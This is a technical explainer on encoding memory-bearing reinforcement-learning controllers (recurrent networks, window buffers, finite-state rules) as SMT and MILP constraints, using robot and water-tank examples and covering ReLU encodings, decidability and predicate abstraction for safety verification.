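# Encoding Policies with Memory as SMT Constraints to Verify Reinforcement Learning Controllers

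## Controllers that remember, and what a solver is asked about them

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment (the machine, road or simulated world the agent acts on) then moves to a new state and produces the next observation. The rule that picks the actions is the policy. It is now usually a neural network, a large function made of simple arithmetic operations with coefficients tuned by training.

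When a trained policy controls a system, people will want to know whether it can ever steer that system into a bad state. Testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try, while verification aims at a proof for every situation in a stated set. One way to get such a proof is to translate the controller into logical formulas and have a program search them for a violation. The translation is fairly routine if the controller reacts only to its current observation, but many controllers also use earlier observations, and the formulas must then represent what the controller remembers.

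### Why the current observation may not be enough

The environment state is everything about the controlled system that affects its next step, whether or not the controller can see it. The observation is the part of that state, or a signal derived from it, that the controller receives at one step. If the observation leaves out something that matters, the environment is partially observable, and the standard mathematical model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door in front of it. Many places in the maze may look exactly the same, and each may call for a different action.

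*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. A robot starts at position 0, at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6, and moves right one unit per step toward a wall at position 7. The wall has two doors, one between altitudes 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. At each step the robot can also move up or down by at most one unit. It always sees its horizontal position, but it gets information about its altitude only once, from a biased beacon at position 1. The beacon reports the true altitude plus 1 or minus 1, with the same error throughout the run, and the robot never learns which. A reading of 1.5 therefore means an altitude of 0.5 or 2.5.

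A controller that sees only its current observation cannot get through reliably. If two runs pass the beacon at altitudes 0 and 6, the controller can react to the reading only in the step when it sees it, which narrows the gap between the runs by at most two units. After that, the observations no longer depend on altitude, so a controller without memory makes the same moves in both runs, and they reach the wall at least four units apart. The distance from the bottom of the lower door to the top of the upper one is only three units, so at least one run misses both doors.

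One remembered number solves the problem. The robot stores the beacon reading as w, adds each later vertical move u to it, and steers w toward 1.5 as fast as the limit allows:

u = max(−1, min(1, 1.5 − w))

Because the bias never changes, w stays exactly one unit above or below the true altitude. If w lies between 1 and 2 when the robot reaches the wall, the robot is in the lower door (bias +1) or the upper one (bias −1), and it doesn't need to determine which. Six moves are enough, since no possible reading is more than 5.5 away from the target.

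### From the history to a memory state

The most general description of such a controller is a function of the history, the full sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, start from this form. With o for observations and a for actions, it reads:

aₜ = πₜ(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The number of inputs grows at every step. A solver works on a formula with a fixed number of variables, and no such formula can represent a function with an unbounded number of inputs.

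The way out is to split the policy into two rules and a memory state h, which is whatever the controller carries from one step to the next:

aₜ = act(oₜ, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = update(oₜ, hₜ)

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) takes this approach. It defines a policy as a function of the sequence of observations, then implements it as one recurrent function that maps an observation and a hidden vector to an action and a new hidden vector. (Sinha and Mahajan also feed the last action into the update, but this adds no information, because the action follows from the observation and the memory.) For the robot after the beacon, h is the number w, the action rule is the clipped expression above, and the update adds u to w. One formula relating o, h, a and the new h then describes every step the controller takes.

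The memory state must have a fixed size, and both rules must use arithmetic that the solver can handle. An agent that stores everything it has seen also has an update rule, but its memory grows without end, so this gains nothing. For the arithmetic, Hosseini and colleagues assume that the policy, the observation function, the environment's behaviour and the sets of starting states can all be written as finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, meet this condition directly, while other networks must first be approximated.

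In planning theory, the memory state is usually the belief, which gives a probability for each environment state based on the history so far. The belief keeps everything relevant to choosing well, but computing it requires an accurate model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. A trained recurrent network instead carries a vector of numbers with no assigned meaning. Whether this vector keeps enough of the history for the policy to act well depends on training. The verifier has to check the policy as it is, even if the vector has lost information the policy needs.

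### What goes into the solver and what comes out

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data has a solution. If some choice of values makes the formula true, the solver returns "satisfiable" along with those values. Otherwise, it returns "unsatisfiable". To prove that a controller is safe, one therefore writes a formula describing a violation and checks whether the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

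For the robot at the wall, with y for its true altitude and b for the bias, the formula has these parts:

- w is between 1 and 2
- either b = +1 and y = w − 1, or b = −1 and y = w + 1
- y is outside both doors

No values satisfy all the constraints at once, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which rules out a collision for every one of the infinitely many possible values of w. If the designer had instead steered w into the interval from 1 to 2.5, the solver could have returned w = 2.2, b = +1, y = 1.2, which puts the robot in the wall. A concrete failure like this is useful for debugging. An "unsatisfiable" result covers only what the formula describes. The formula here contains no drift, so the proof does not apply if the real beacon's bias drifts during the run.

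In the search described in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), one part of the solver chooses which side of each "or" to make true. This leaves a list of linear inequalities, and a second part, typically the simplex algorithm, checks whether the list has a solution. If it has none, the solver rules out that combination and tries another. The problem takes polynomial time when the formula has no "or", but is NP-complete otherwise, and the known methods then need time exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case. Each ReLU adds an "or", because either its input is positive and its output equals the input, or its input is not positive and its output is zero. Most of the time needed to verify a network comes from these choices. For polynomial inequalities, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time, and if the formulas include exponentials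 or cosines, no algorithm can decide every case. For this reason, the field strongly prefers piecewise-linear formulas.

Much of the work on recurrent policies uses a different kind of program, a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). It takes linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. MILP has no "or", but a variable that can only be 0 or 1 does the same job. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and earlier analysis has shown that x lies between a negative number l and a positive number m. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the usual encoding with a switch d:

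y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ m·d, y ≤ x − l·(1 − d)

With d = 1 the inequalities force y = x, and with d = 0 they force y = 0. The textbook treats SMT over linear real arithmetic and MILP as equivalent problems, and says MILP solvers may sometimes be faster. Unlike MILP, SMT can combine linear arithmetic with formulas about machine integers or text strings, which matters when the network is part of ordinary software. Verifying a controller and an environment that are entirely piecewise-linear requires little of this extra expressiveness, and Hosseini and colleagues use MILP.

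### Sound, complete, and the counterexample that is not one

A verification method is sound if every proof it reports is correct. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a method as complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real, and lists termination as a separate requirement. A method that is sound, complete and terminating always gives the correct verdict. Such methods exist for single ReLU networks, with the drawback just described.

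Many methods give up completeness to save time by using over-approximation, which replaces the exact description of a system with one that includes everything the system can do and possibly more. If the larger set of behaviors contains no violation, the real system has none either. But a violation in the larger set may be a spurious counterexample, meaning one that the real system cannot produce. In the robot example, Pan and colleagues consider replacing the exact relation between w and y with the looser w − 1 ≤ y ≤ w + 1, which holds in every run. A solver given this version can return w = 1.5 and y = 1.5, which places the robot in the wall between the doors, although in the real system y always differs from w by exactly one. The controller is still as safe as before, but the looser description is too coarse to prove it.

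Over-approximation is hard to avoid with the smooth activation functions used in many recurrent networks. For one such function, the sigmoid, the textbook divides the input range into intervals and lets the output take any value between fixed bounds on each interval. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be any value from 0.5 to 0.73. Using more, narrower intervals produces fewer spurious counterexamples but a larger formula.

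The textbook also applies "sound" and "complete" to encodings, where a sound encoding misses no behaviour of the network and a complete one adds none. Both terms describe methods in theory, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the sophisticated underlying solvers may include heuristics that break soundness.

### One decision or a whole run

The textbook's example of a collision-avoidance network for aircraft shows the kind of question that verifiers handle best. The network receives the two aircraft's speeds, the distance between them, two angles and the previous action. It gives each possible manoeuvre a score, and the controller picks the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away and the controller's own aircraft is fast. The query involves one evaluation of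 the network and does not consider where the aircraft will be a minute later. It also does not require the previous action, a small piece of memory, to be one that the controller would actually have taken on the way to that situation.

A closed-loop check follows the controller and its environment together, since each action changes the environment state and therefore the next observation. It checks that no run from any permitted start ever reaches an unsafe state. This matters because small errors that are harmless at each step can add up to a collision over a long run. The closed-loop question is also much harder. Hosseini and colleagues show that it is decidable for a fixed number of steps in their linear setting, but undecidable in general when the property has to hold for all time. No method for the unlimited question can therefore be sound, complete and certain to finish.

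*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they check one decision (step-wise) or whole runs (multi-step), and how strong a guarantee they give. It judges step-wise tools to be the most mature class. Its comparison table has more than a dozen step-wise entries and three multi-step ones, none of which lists recurrent networks among the architectures it handles. Multi-step verification also still lacks standard benchmarks. The survey somewhat understates the progress on recurrent policies, because it divides earlier work into finite-state abstractions and reachability analysis with known dynamics. This omits the constraint-solving approach of Hosseini and colleagues, who verify recurrent agents in a closed loop with their environments.

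Memory also makes the two kinds of check harder to separate. A recurrent policy's action depends on its hidden vector, so even a formula for one decision on one observation must specify which hidden vectors to consider. If it admits every vector within some numerical range, the solver may return one that no actual run produces, making the counterexample spurious. Marzari and colleagues therefore state the problem in terms of feasible hidden states, those that some realizable history leads to. Which histories are realizable depends on how the policy and the environment interact over many steps, so checking even a single decision involves the closed loop.

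There are five main approaches to representing memory in the formulas. The first three keep the policy and search for a proof. One stores a fixed window of recent observations, another unrolls the recurrent network by copying it once per time step, and the third looks for an invariant, a set of joint environment and memory states that contains every start and that no step leaves. The fourth approach replaces the network with a small finite-state controller, which has finitely many memory nodes and explicit rules. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) uses this kind of policy. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the fifth approach, which estimates from sampled histories how often the policy fails.

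## The constraints for one step: action, memory update and successor state

A controller with memory and its environment change together, so a formula for one step has to relate the pair before the step to the pair after it. By convention, plain letters stand for values before the step and primed letters for values after it: x and x′ for the environment state, m and m′ for the memory state. With o for the observation and a for the action, the formula is a conjunction, which holds only if all of its parts hold:

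Step = Observe(x, o) ∧ Act(o, m, a) ∧ Update(o, m, m′) ∧ Succ(x, a, x′)

Act is the action constraint, Update is the memory-update constraint, and Succ is the successor constraint. Observe gives the sensor's output in each environment state. Hosseini and colleagues build their recurrent agents from the same parts. In their systems, the environment may respond to one action in several ways, so Succ may permit several successors.

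The solver treats all these variables as unknowns. It can assign x′ first and then search for an x that leads to it, and it can use any value the formula does not exclude. If the encoding leaves a value free that the real system fixes, the solver may therefore return spurious counterexamples. Excluding a value that the real system can take is worse, because the solver may then report a false proof.

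### A tank with one bit of memory

Suppose a water tank's level x is a whole number. A sensor reports "low" if x ≤ 2, "high" if x ≥ 8, and "mid" otherwise. The memory m is either "fill" or "drain". In each cycle, the controller raises the level by 1 if m is "fill" or lowers it by 1 if m is "drain", and the sensor then reads the new level. Then m becomes "fill" if the reading is low, becomes "drain" if it is high, and otherwise stays the same. The tank starts at level 5 with m = "fill", and the level must stay between 2 and 8.

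- Act: a = m
- Succ: (a = fill ∧ x′ = x + 1) ∨ (a = drain ∧ x′ = x − 1)
- Observe: (x′ ≤ 2 ∧ o′ = low) ∨ (x′ ≥ 8 ∧ o′ = high) ∨ (3 ≤ x′ ≤ 7 ∧ o′ = mid)
- Update: (o′ = low ∧ m′ = fill) ∨ (o′ = high ∧ m′ = drain) ∨ (o′ = mid ∧ m′ = m)
- Start: x = 5 ∧ m = fill
- Bad: x′ < 2 ∨ x′ > 8

The observation has a prime because the sensor reads the level after the move. From the start, the pair (x, m) runs through (6, fill), (7, fill), (8, drain), (7, drain) and so on down to (3, drain), (2, fill), and then back up, so the tank is safe.

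The query Start ∧ Step ∧ Bad is unsatisfiable, since the only possible new level is 6. That covers one step from one state. A natural way to cover more is to begin from every permitted level at once:

2 ≤ x ≤ 8 ∧ Step ∧ Bad

Now the solver returns a violation with x = 8, m = fill, a = fill and x′ = 9. The only other solution is the symmetric case, x = 2 with m = drain, which leads to level 1. Both are spurious. A tank that has stayed in range can reach level 8 only by rising from 7, and when it does, the sensor reads "high" and m becomes "drain". The pair (8, fill) therefore never occurs, but the solver can start there because the query leaves m unconstrained. Restricting m to its two legal values does not help, because "fill" and "drain" would both still be allowed at every level. The query needs an invariant that specifies which memory values can occur at each level.

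The rules above are lists of cases, and SMT solvers also accept them as nested if-then-else terms, where ite(c, s, t) equals s if c is true and t otherwise:

m′ = ite(o′ = low, fill, ite(o′ = high, drain, m))

An advantage of the if-then-else form is that it always yields exactly one value. Suppose the designer mistypes the middle case of the sensor as 3 ≤ x′ ≤ 6, so that level 7 has no reading. If the cases are joined by "or", no solution has x′ = 7, so the tank appears unable to rise past 6 and the solver will report that it never overflows, whatever the controller does at the top. If the designer writes the cases as implications instead (if x′ ≤ 2 then o′ = low, and so on), the reading at level 7 is unconstrained, which adds behaviours to the model but removes none. The designer can catch the mistake by querying the solver for a level that satisfies none of the three conditions.

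For a MILP solver, the values "fill" and "drain" must be encoded as numbers. If m is 1 for "fill" and 0 for "drain", the action and successor constraints reduce to one linear equation, x′ = x + 2m − 1. The sensor thresholds still require binary switching variables.

### When the controller reads, stores and acts

Whether this tank is safe depends on where a single prime is placed. Suppose the controller reads the sensor before the move and updates its memory from that reading, but still acts on the old memory. Starting from (5, fill), the tank reaches (8, fill), because the last reading came from level 7 and was "mid". At level 8 the sensor reads "high", but the controller still acts on "fill", so the fourth step raises the level to 9.

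A controller can also read first, update its memory, and then act on the updated value. This controller also reaches (8, fill), but it switches to "drain" before the water level changes, so the level falls to 7.

| Order within a cycle | Action | New memory depends on | Levels reached | Does (8, fill) occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| act, move, read, store | a = m | new reading o′ and m | 2 to 8 | no |
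| read, act on old memory, store, move | a = m | old reading o and m | 1 to 9 | yes |
| read, store, act on new memory, move | a = m′ | old reading o and m | 2 to 8 | yes |

The two safe versions produce the same sequence of levels. They differ only in whether they record the state before or after the controller processes the reading. So whether (8, fill) is a spurious state depends on when the formula records the memory, and a condition that is true under one convention may be false under the other.

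In the equations of Hosseini and colleagues, the current observation and hidden vector together determine both the action and the next hidden vector. The tank fits this form if its action rule is the update rule, a = Update(o, m), as in the last row of the table. Keeping a = m in their form gives the unsafe controller in the middle row. The formula has to follow the order of operations in the deployed code, including any delay between sensor and actuator.

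### ReLU networks as cases and as inequalities

In a trained controller, network layers take the place of the tank's rules. A simple recurrent layer computes

h′ = ReLU(W·h + U·o + b)

where W, U and b are coefficients that no longer change after training. Multiplying an unknown by a constant keeps a formula linear, so everything inside the brackets is linear in h and o. Only the ReLU needs a case distinction. With x now standing for the input of one unit and y for its output, it reads:

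(x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x)

Fixing each ReLU unit as active or inactive reduces the network to a list of linear equations and inequalities. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the network's exact behaviour is the union of the solution sets of these lists. A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ such sets, though many may be empty.

In MILP, as before, a switch d takes the place of the "or". With l negative and u positive as the bounds on x, the inequalities are

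y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l·(1 − d), y ≤ u·d, d ∈ {0, 1}

This is the "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant M that older versions use in place of l and u. The inequalities fix the output and also restrict the input x, which must lie between l and 0 when d = 0 and between 0 and u when d = 1.

The bounds therefore act as constraints, so they must be valid. Suppose the verifier assumes u = 3 but the real input can reach 4. With d = 1 the output would have to be both 4 and at most 3, and with d = 0 it would have to be both 0 and at least 4. The solver would exclude a behaviour that the network has, and any proof based on this encoding would be unsound. Gokavarapu proves that the SMT and MILP forms have solutions in exactly the same cases, provided the bounds are valid. The SMT form does not need bounds.

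Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding correct but slow the solver. A MILP solver typically begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, and uses the solutions to this easier problem to prune its search. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) shows that, with separate bounds l and u, the relaxed constraints describe the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph, a triangle. No tighter convex relaxation is possible from the bounds on x alone. Other researchers used a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes the resulting bounds as slightly worse. The difference can be large when l and u differ greatly in size. For example, if l = −1 and u = 9, the true output at x = 0 is 0, but the relaxed encoding allows outputs up to 0.9 with separate bounds and up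 to 4.5 with M = 9.

If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit is always on or always off and needs no switch. Much of the practical effort goes into finding such units, and memory makes this harder. The bounds on a recurrent unit's input depend on the range of the old hidden vector h, which the verifier must fix before computing which hidden vectors can occur. A wide range for h is safe, but it leaves more switches undecided and admits more spurious memories.

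### Picking the action with the highest score

Many controllers compute one score q per action and take the action with the highest score. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) encodes the choice of action i as qᵢ > qⱼ for every other action j. Because the inequality is strict, if two actions tie for the top score, no action satisfies its constraint and the formula contains no step from that state. The deployed program still acts there, typically taking whichever tied action comes first in its list. A proof should cover this case even though exact ties may be rare.

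There are two simple repairs. The first copies the program's tie-breaking rule, requiring action i to score strictly higher than the actions listed before it and at least as high as those listed after it. The second uses ≥ throughout, so the formula admits every tied action. This over-approximates the policy and works even if nobody knows how the program breaks ties.

MILP has no strict inequalities, so the version with ≥ is the natural one there. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) describes the standard encoding of a maximum, with one switch zᵢ per candidate:

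t ≥ qᵢ and t ≤ qᵢ + M·(1 − zᵢ) for every i, with exactly one zᵢ equal to 1

The switch that equals 1 marks the selected action. A tighter variant replaces M with differences between known bounds on the scores. It also drops any action whose upper bound is below the largest lower bound, since that action cannot have the highest score.

### What the environment permits

Vinzent and colleagues describe the environment by operators. An operator has an action label, a guard (a condition under which it can fire) and an update that assigns new values to some of the variables. Their version of Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, has one operator in which a move succeeds and another in which it fails and adds to a cost counter. Both have the same label, so the policy chooses the action and the environment chooses the outcome. For a given action, the successor constraint is an "or"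 over the operators with its label, and each branch has this form:

guard(v) ∧ v′ = update(v) for the variables that change ∧ v′ = v for all others

The last part is easy to forget because in ordinary programming a variable keeps its value unless the program changes it. If the formula for moving block A omits the condition that block B stays put, the solver can choose any new position for B, including one that causes a violation. Vinzent and colleagues avoid writing these conditions out. Each of their queries concerns a single operator, so they reuse the old variable for anything the operator doesn't change.

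The environment model should not include an "unchanged" condition for the memory state m, because the controller updates m even though the environment does not. If the tank's environment model contained m′ = m, it would contradict the Update constraint whenever the level arrives at 8 with m = fill. The formula would then exclude that step, and the solver would again prove safety only because the step is missing.

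*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) also allows an operator to assign a real-valued variable any value in a given interval, rather than an exact one, which is convenient for representing disturbances.

An action is applicable in a state if the guard of at least one of its operators holds there. In the 2022 setting a policy could choose an inapplicable action, and the run then simply ended. Such a policy can count as safe because it stalls. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, instead encode a filter that takes the highest score among applicable actions only. For action i to win, every other action j must satisfy

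qᵢ > qⱼ ∨ no operator of action j has a true guard

Written as a single disjunction, the formula can become very large, because the solver Vinzent and Hoffmann use requires each disjunction to be a flat list of alternatives. Suppose action j has eight operators and each guard is a conjunction of four inequalities. All eight guards are false only if at least one inequality fails in each, so a single list has to cover all 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to choose one inequality from each guard. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead write a separate disjunction for each operator, which states that either qᵢ > qⱼ or one of that guard's four inequalities fails. This gives eight lists of five alternatives each, and their conjunction is equivalent to the original formula.

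### Gated units and the limits of linear arithmetic

The networks that practitioners most often use for memory are not plain ReLU layers. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) control what they keep through gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell state c and an output vector h, so its memory state in the formula is the pair. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, give the full equations, whose last two lines are:

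c′ = forget · c + input · candidate

h′ = output · tanh(c′)

The three gates are sigmoids of linear sums of h and the observation, and the candidate is a tanh of another such sum. The dots multiply the vectors entry by entry. A GRU carries a single vector. In the form that *Diagonal RNNs in Symbolic Music Modeling* (2017) gives, it computes

candidate = tanh(W·(write · h) + U·o)

h′ = forget · h + (1 − forget) · candidate

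*Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) compares the GRU and the LSTM and notes that both retain memory through the same product of forget gate and old state. The GRU has another product inside its candidate, and the LSTM has another at its output.

These equations are nonlinear for two reasons. First, they multiply the forget gate by the old memory, and both are unknowns. Their product is nonlinear even if a piecewise-linear function replaces the sigmoid, unless the gate can only be 0 or 1. Big-M inequalities can encode the product of a binary variable and a bounded number, as they do for a ReLU, so a network with binary gates would remain within MILP. Second, the sigmoid and tanh contain exponentials.

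Formulas with products but no exponentials are still decidable, though deciding them takes far more computation. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) reports that adding the sine makes the problem undecidable even with one variable. With the exponential instead, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with sigmoid or tanh units is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential is. So nobody knows whether a complete and terminating verifier for a single step of an LSTM can exist.

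| Controller or environment | What its one-step formula contains | Theory | Is there a decision algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with finite memory, whole-number state | cases, sums, comparisons | linear integer arithmetic | yes |
| Decision trees and sums of trees | comparisons with constants, sums of leaf values | linear real arithmetic | yes |
| ReLU network, with or without recurrence | linear sums, one "or" per unit | linear real arithmetic, plus integers if the state has them | yes |
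| Gated network with piecewise-linear gates | products of two unknowns | polynomial real arithmetic | yes, at much greater cost |
| LSTM or GRU | products and exponentials | real arithmetic with the exponential | unknown |
| Environment with sines, such as a pendulum | trigonometric functions | real arithmetic with the sine | no |

Solvers exist for the harder theories. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues extended Yices2 to handle sines and exponentials, and it outperformed the established solvers MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal on 2,512 test formulas. Besides "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", it can return "δ-satisfiable", meaning a solution exists if every inequality is loosened by a small tolerance δ. An "unsatisfiable" result from such a solver still proves that the formula has no solution, but a "δ-satisfiable" result may be a spurious counterexample.

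The more common approach is to enclose the difficult terms between linear bounds. Lin and colleagues bound the product of a sigmoid and a tanh between two planes, choosing both planes together so that the solid between them has a small volume and surface area. Earlier work fitted each plane separately to sampled points. A plane fitted this way can cross the function's surface between samples, so that method had to check for crossings and shift the planes afterwards.

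Even the best linear bounds are loose when little is known about the gate. For example, suppose the gate can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the memory value anywhere between −1 and 1. At gate 0.5 and memory 0, their product is 0, but the tightest linear bounds over the whole range allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. This slack enters the new memory state, which is an input to the next step.

Hosseini and colleagues list LSTMs among the models their formulation can accommodate, arguing that linear pieces can approximate nonlinear systems as closely as needed. Their experiments use recurrent networks whose constraints are already piecewise-linear. Transformer policies use attention to read a whole sequence of past inputs. Marzari and colleagues point out that attention and the softmax function inside it also break the piecewise-linear assumption, and that these models have no explicit recurrent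 state to write an Update constraint for.

### Policy predicate abstraction

A one-step formula can support a proof about whole runs without being copied many times. One way to do this is policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent and colleagues introduced in 2022. The user supplies predicates, which are linear conditions on the state such as x ≥ y. States that agree on all predicates form one abstract state. For pairs of abstract states A and B, the verifier checks whether A contains a concrete state where the policy picks an action that can lead to a state in B. If so, it draws an arrow from A to B. If no path of arrows leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

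Their own small example has variables x and y between 0 and 5 and the single predicate x ≥ y. An operator with guard x ≥ y reduces x by 1. Can it lead from "x ≥ y" to "x < y"? The formula is

x ≥ y ∧ x′ = x − 1 ∧ ¬(x′ ≥ y)

together with the range limits, and x = y = 1 satisfies it. To ask the same question about a policy, one adds the network's constraints with x and y as inputs, plus the condition that this operator's action has the highest score. The query may now become unsatisfiable, if the policy never picks the action where it would matter.

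The method over-approximates because one concrete state in A may allow the step to B while a different state in B allows the step to C. A path of arrows therefore need not correspond to any real run. A later version, from 2023, examines each such path and adds predicates until the path disappears or turns out to be real.

Using the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 for every query made the method impractically slow on nearly every benchmark, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Marabou, a solver specialised for ReLU networks, is much faster but works with real numbers, while the state variables were integers. Vinzent and colleagues therefore let the variables be real at first. If there is no real solution, there is no integer solution either. If Marabou returns, say, x = 2.4, they run two new queries, one with x ≤ 2 and one with x ≥ 3. This gives exact answers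 without using Z3 to analyse the network.

With this version they proved the Blocksworld policies safe once the predicates captured everything except the cost of moves. On the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, they proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. Abstraction failed on the racing task Racetrack, where no proof succeeded until the predicates distinguished every state, while enumerating the states verified each policy in under a second. On all the other tasks, enumeration ran out of memory and unrolling the formula step by step handled at most seven steps. Verification with a fixed policy sometimes took less computation than verification that ignored the policy, because a policy visits only part of the state space.

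The applicability filter initially undid much of this progress. On a four-block task that took 27 seconds without the filter, the direct encoding took 41,459 seconds with it. Vinzent and Hoffmann reduced this to 40 seconds. The most effective single step on this task was deleting conditions that the known bounds on the variables already settle. This step alone reduced the time to 44 seconds, compared with 113 for the separate disjunctions alone. On the six-block tasks, however, they needed the separate disjunctions to get any result. They conclude that filtering now takes little longer than not filtering, but this holds only for the small tasks. A six-block policy took 22,756 seconds with the filter and 98 without it, and several others hit the limit of 12 hours and 4 GB only with the filter. The filter is still worth having, because one 8-puzzle policy was safe without it and unsafe with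 it, presumably because the policy had been avoiding unsafe states by stalling.

The abstraction works for any policy, not just neural networks, as long as some solver can determine whether the policy can move from A to B. Jain and colleagues applied it to sums of decision trees, using Veritas, a specialised solver that accepts only simple ranges for each variable. To express a condition such as y − x = 3, they added trees that subtract a large penalty from the chosen action's score whenever the condition fails, so that the action cannot be chosen in those cases. Veritas outperformed Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi on all but the smallest tasks. The tree policies were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural policies they were trained from, and were of similar quality.

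Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, went back to the generic solver Z3 and changed the policy instead. Each hidden unit in their networks is an "and" or an "or" of true-or-false features, and only the final scores are sums. They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 benchmarks and gave the verifier 24 hours for each. It reached a verdict on 5 of the ordinary policies, 12 of the networks trained to copy their choices, and 16 of those trained to copy their scores. In the most striking case, the time fell from 22,528 to 43 seconds.

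Most of the additional verdicts were "unsafe". The verifier proved safety for four neural policies and four of the imitations trained on scores. The imitations trained on scores were also worse controllers. The versions easiest to verify reached the goal in 57% of test runs on average, compared with 83% for their teachers. A proof that an imitation is safe also does not establish that the original network is safe. The study does show that the form of a policy strongly affects how well a generic solver can verify it. Taking the features from conditions already in the environment model, instead of using one feature per variable value, cut the average rule from 47 conditions to 6 in the networks trained on choices, and the solver timed out less often.

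### What memory would add to the abstraction

All of these policies are memoryless and map the complete current state to an action. Extending policy predicate abstraction to a controller with memory would require several changes to the query. The network would read o and m instead of x, with an Observe constraint linking o to x. Each memory variable would need an old copy, a new copy and a starting value. The network would output m′ as well as the scores, so an update would no longer be the simple linear assignment that operators now contain.

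With these constraints, a ReLU policy can still be encoded in linear arithmetic. A hidden vector of real numbers doesn't rule the method out either, since Jain and colleagues found that real-valued state variables require no change to the abstraction itself. Choosing the predicates is harder. If the tank's predicates involve only x, the abstract state "level 8" contains both (8, drain) and (8, fill), so it has a transition to level 9 and the verifier encounters the spurious step again. Adding the predicate m = fill separates the two cases, and with suitable thresholds on the level, the search never reaches "level 8 and filling".

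The predicate to add is obvious for the tank. It is less obvious for a trained hidden vector, because the vector's entries have no assigned meaning and useful predicates may have to combine many of them with the environment state. Each added predicate can also double the number of abstract states. Automatic refinement might find suitable predicates, but the published experiments apply it only to variables that describe the environment.

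## Storing a fixed window of past observations in the state

Many controllers store the last n observations, rather than a hidden vector, and feed all of them to the network at every step. The memory state is a list of measurements, so a designer can directly write a condition such as "packet loss was high in each of the last ten steps".

The network that reads the list is feedforward and takes n observations as input instead of one, so solvers such as Marabou can handle it without changes. The verifier only has to add a rule for how the list changes from one step to the next.

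### The shift constraint

Let w₁ to wₙ be the stored observations, oldest first. At each step every entry moves one place, the oldest drops out, and the new observation o′ takes the last place:

w′₁ = w₂, w′₂ = w₃, …, w′ₙ₋₁ = wₙ, w′ₙ = o′

This shift constraint is the memory-update constraint for a window. It consists entirely of equations between variables, so it needs no "or", switches or bounds. It also reduces the number of unknowns, because consecutive windows share all but one entry. Over k steps the network takes k windows of n observations as input, but only n + k − 1 of these k·n observations are distinct. For example, Aurora, a controller discussed below, takes three numbers for each of ten past steps. Five copies of its network have 150 inputs in total, and the shift constraint leaves only 42 of them free.

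Without the constraint, the solver could give the network a history of constant packet loss at one step and a history of no loss at the next, and then report a violation that depends on the jump.

### How long the window must be

In the water tank example from the previous section, a single bit can replace a window of six readings. The controller acts on the most recent reading other than "mid". The tank reads "mid" at levels 3 to 7, so it gives five "mid" readings in a row both when falling from level 8 and when rising from level 2. The last five readings are therefore the same at level 3 while falling and at level 7 while rising, but the controller must drain in the first case and fill in the second. A sixth reading distinguishes the two cases, because it is "high" in the first and "low" in the second.

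A controller that stores five readings may still be safe. If it fills the tank whenever all five are "mid", the level starts rising again at 3 instead of 2 and stays between 3 and 8. But a proof about this controller does not apply to the original, which behaves differently.

The required window length depends on the environment. If the "mid" range had 50 levels, the controller would need 51 readings. If the water could stand still for an unknown time, no fixed number would be enough. The one-bit controller would work in both cases without modification.

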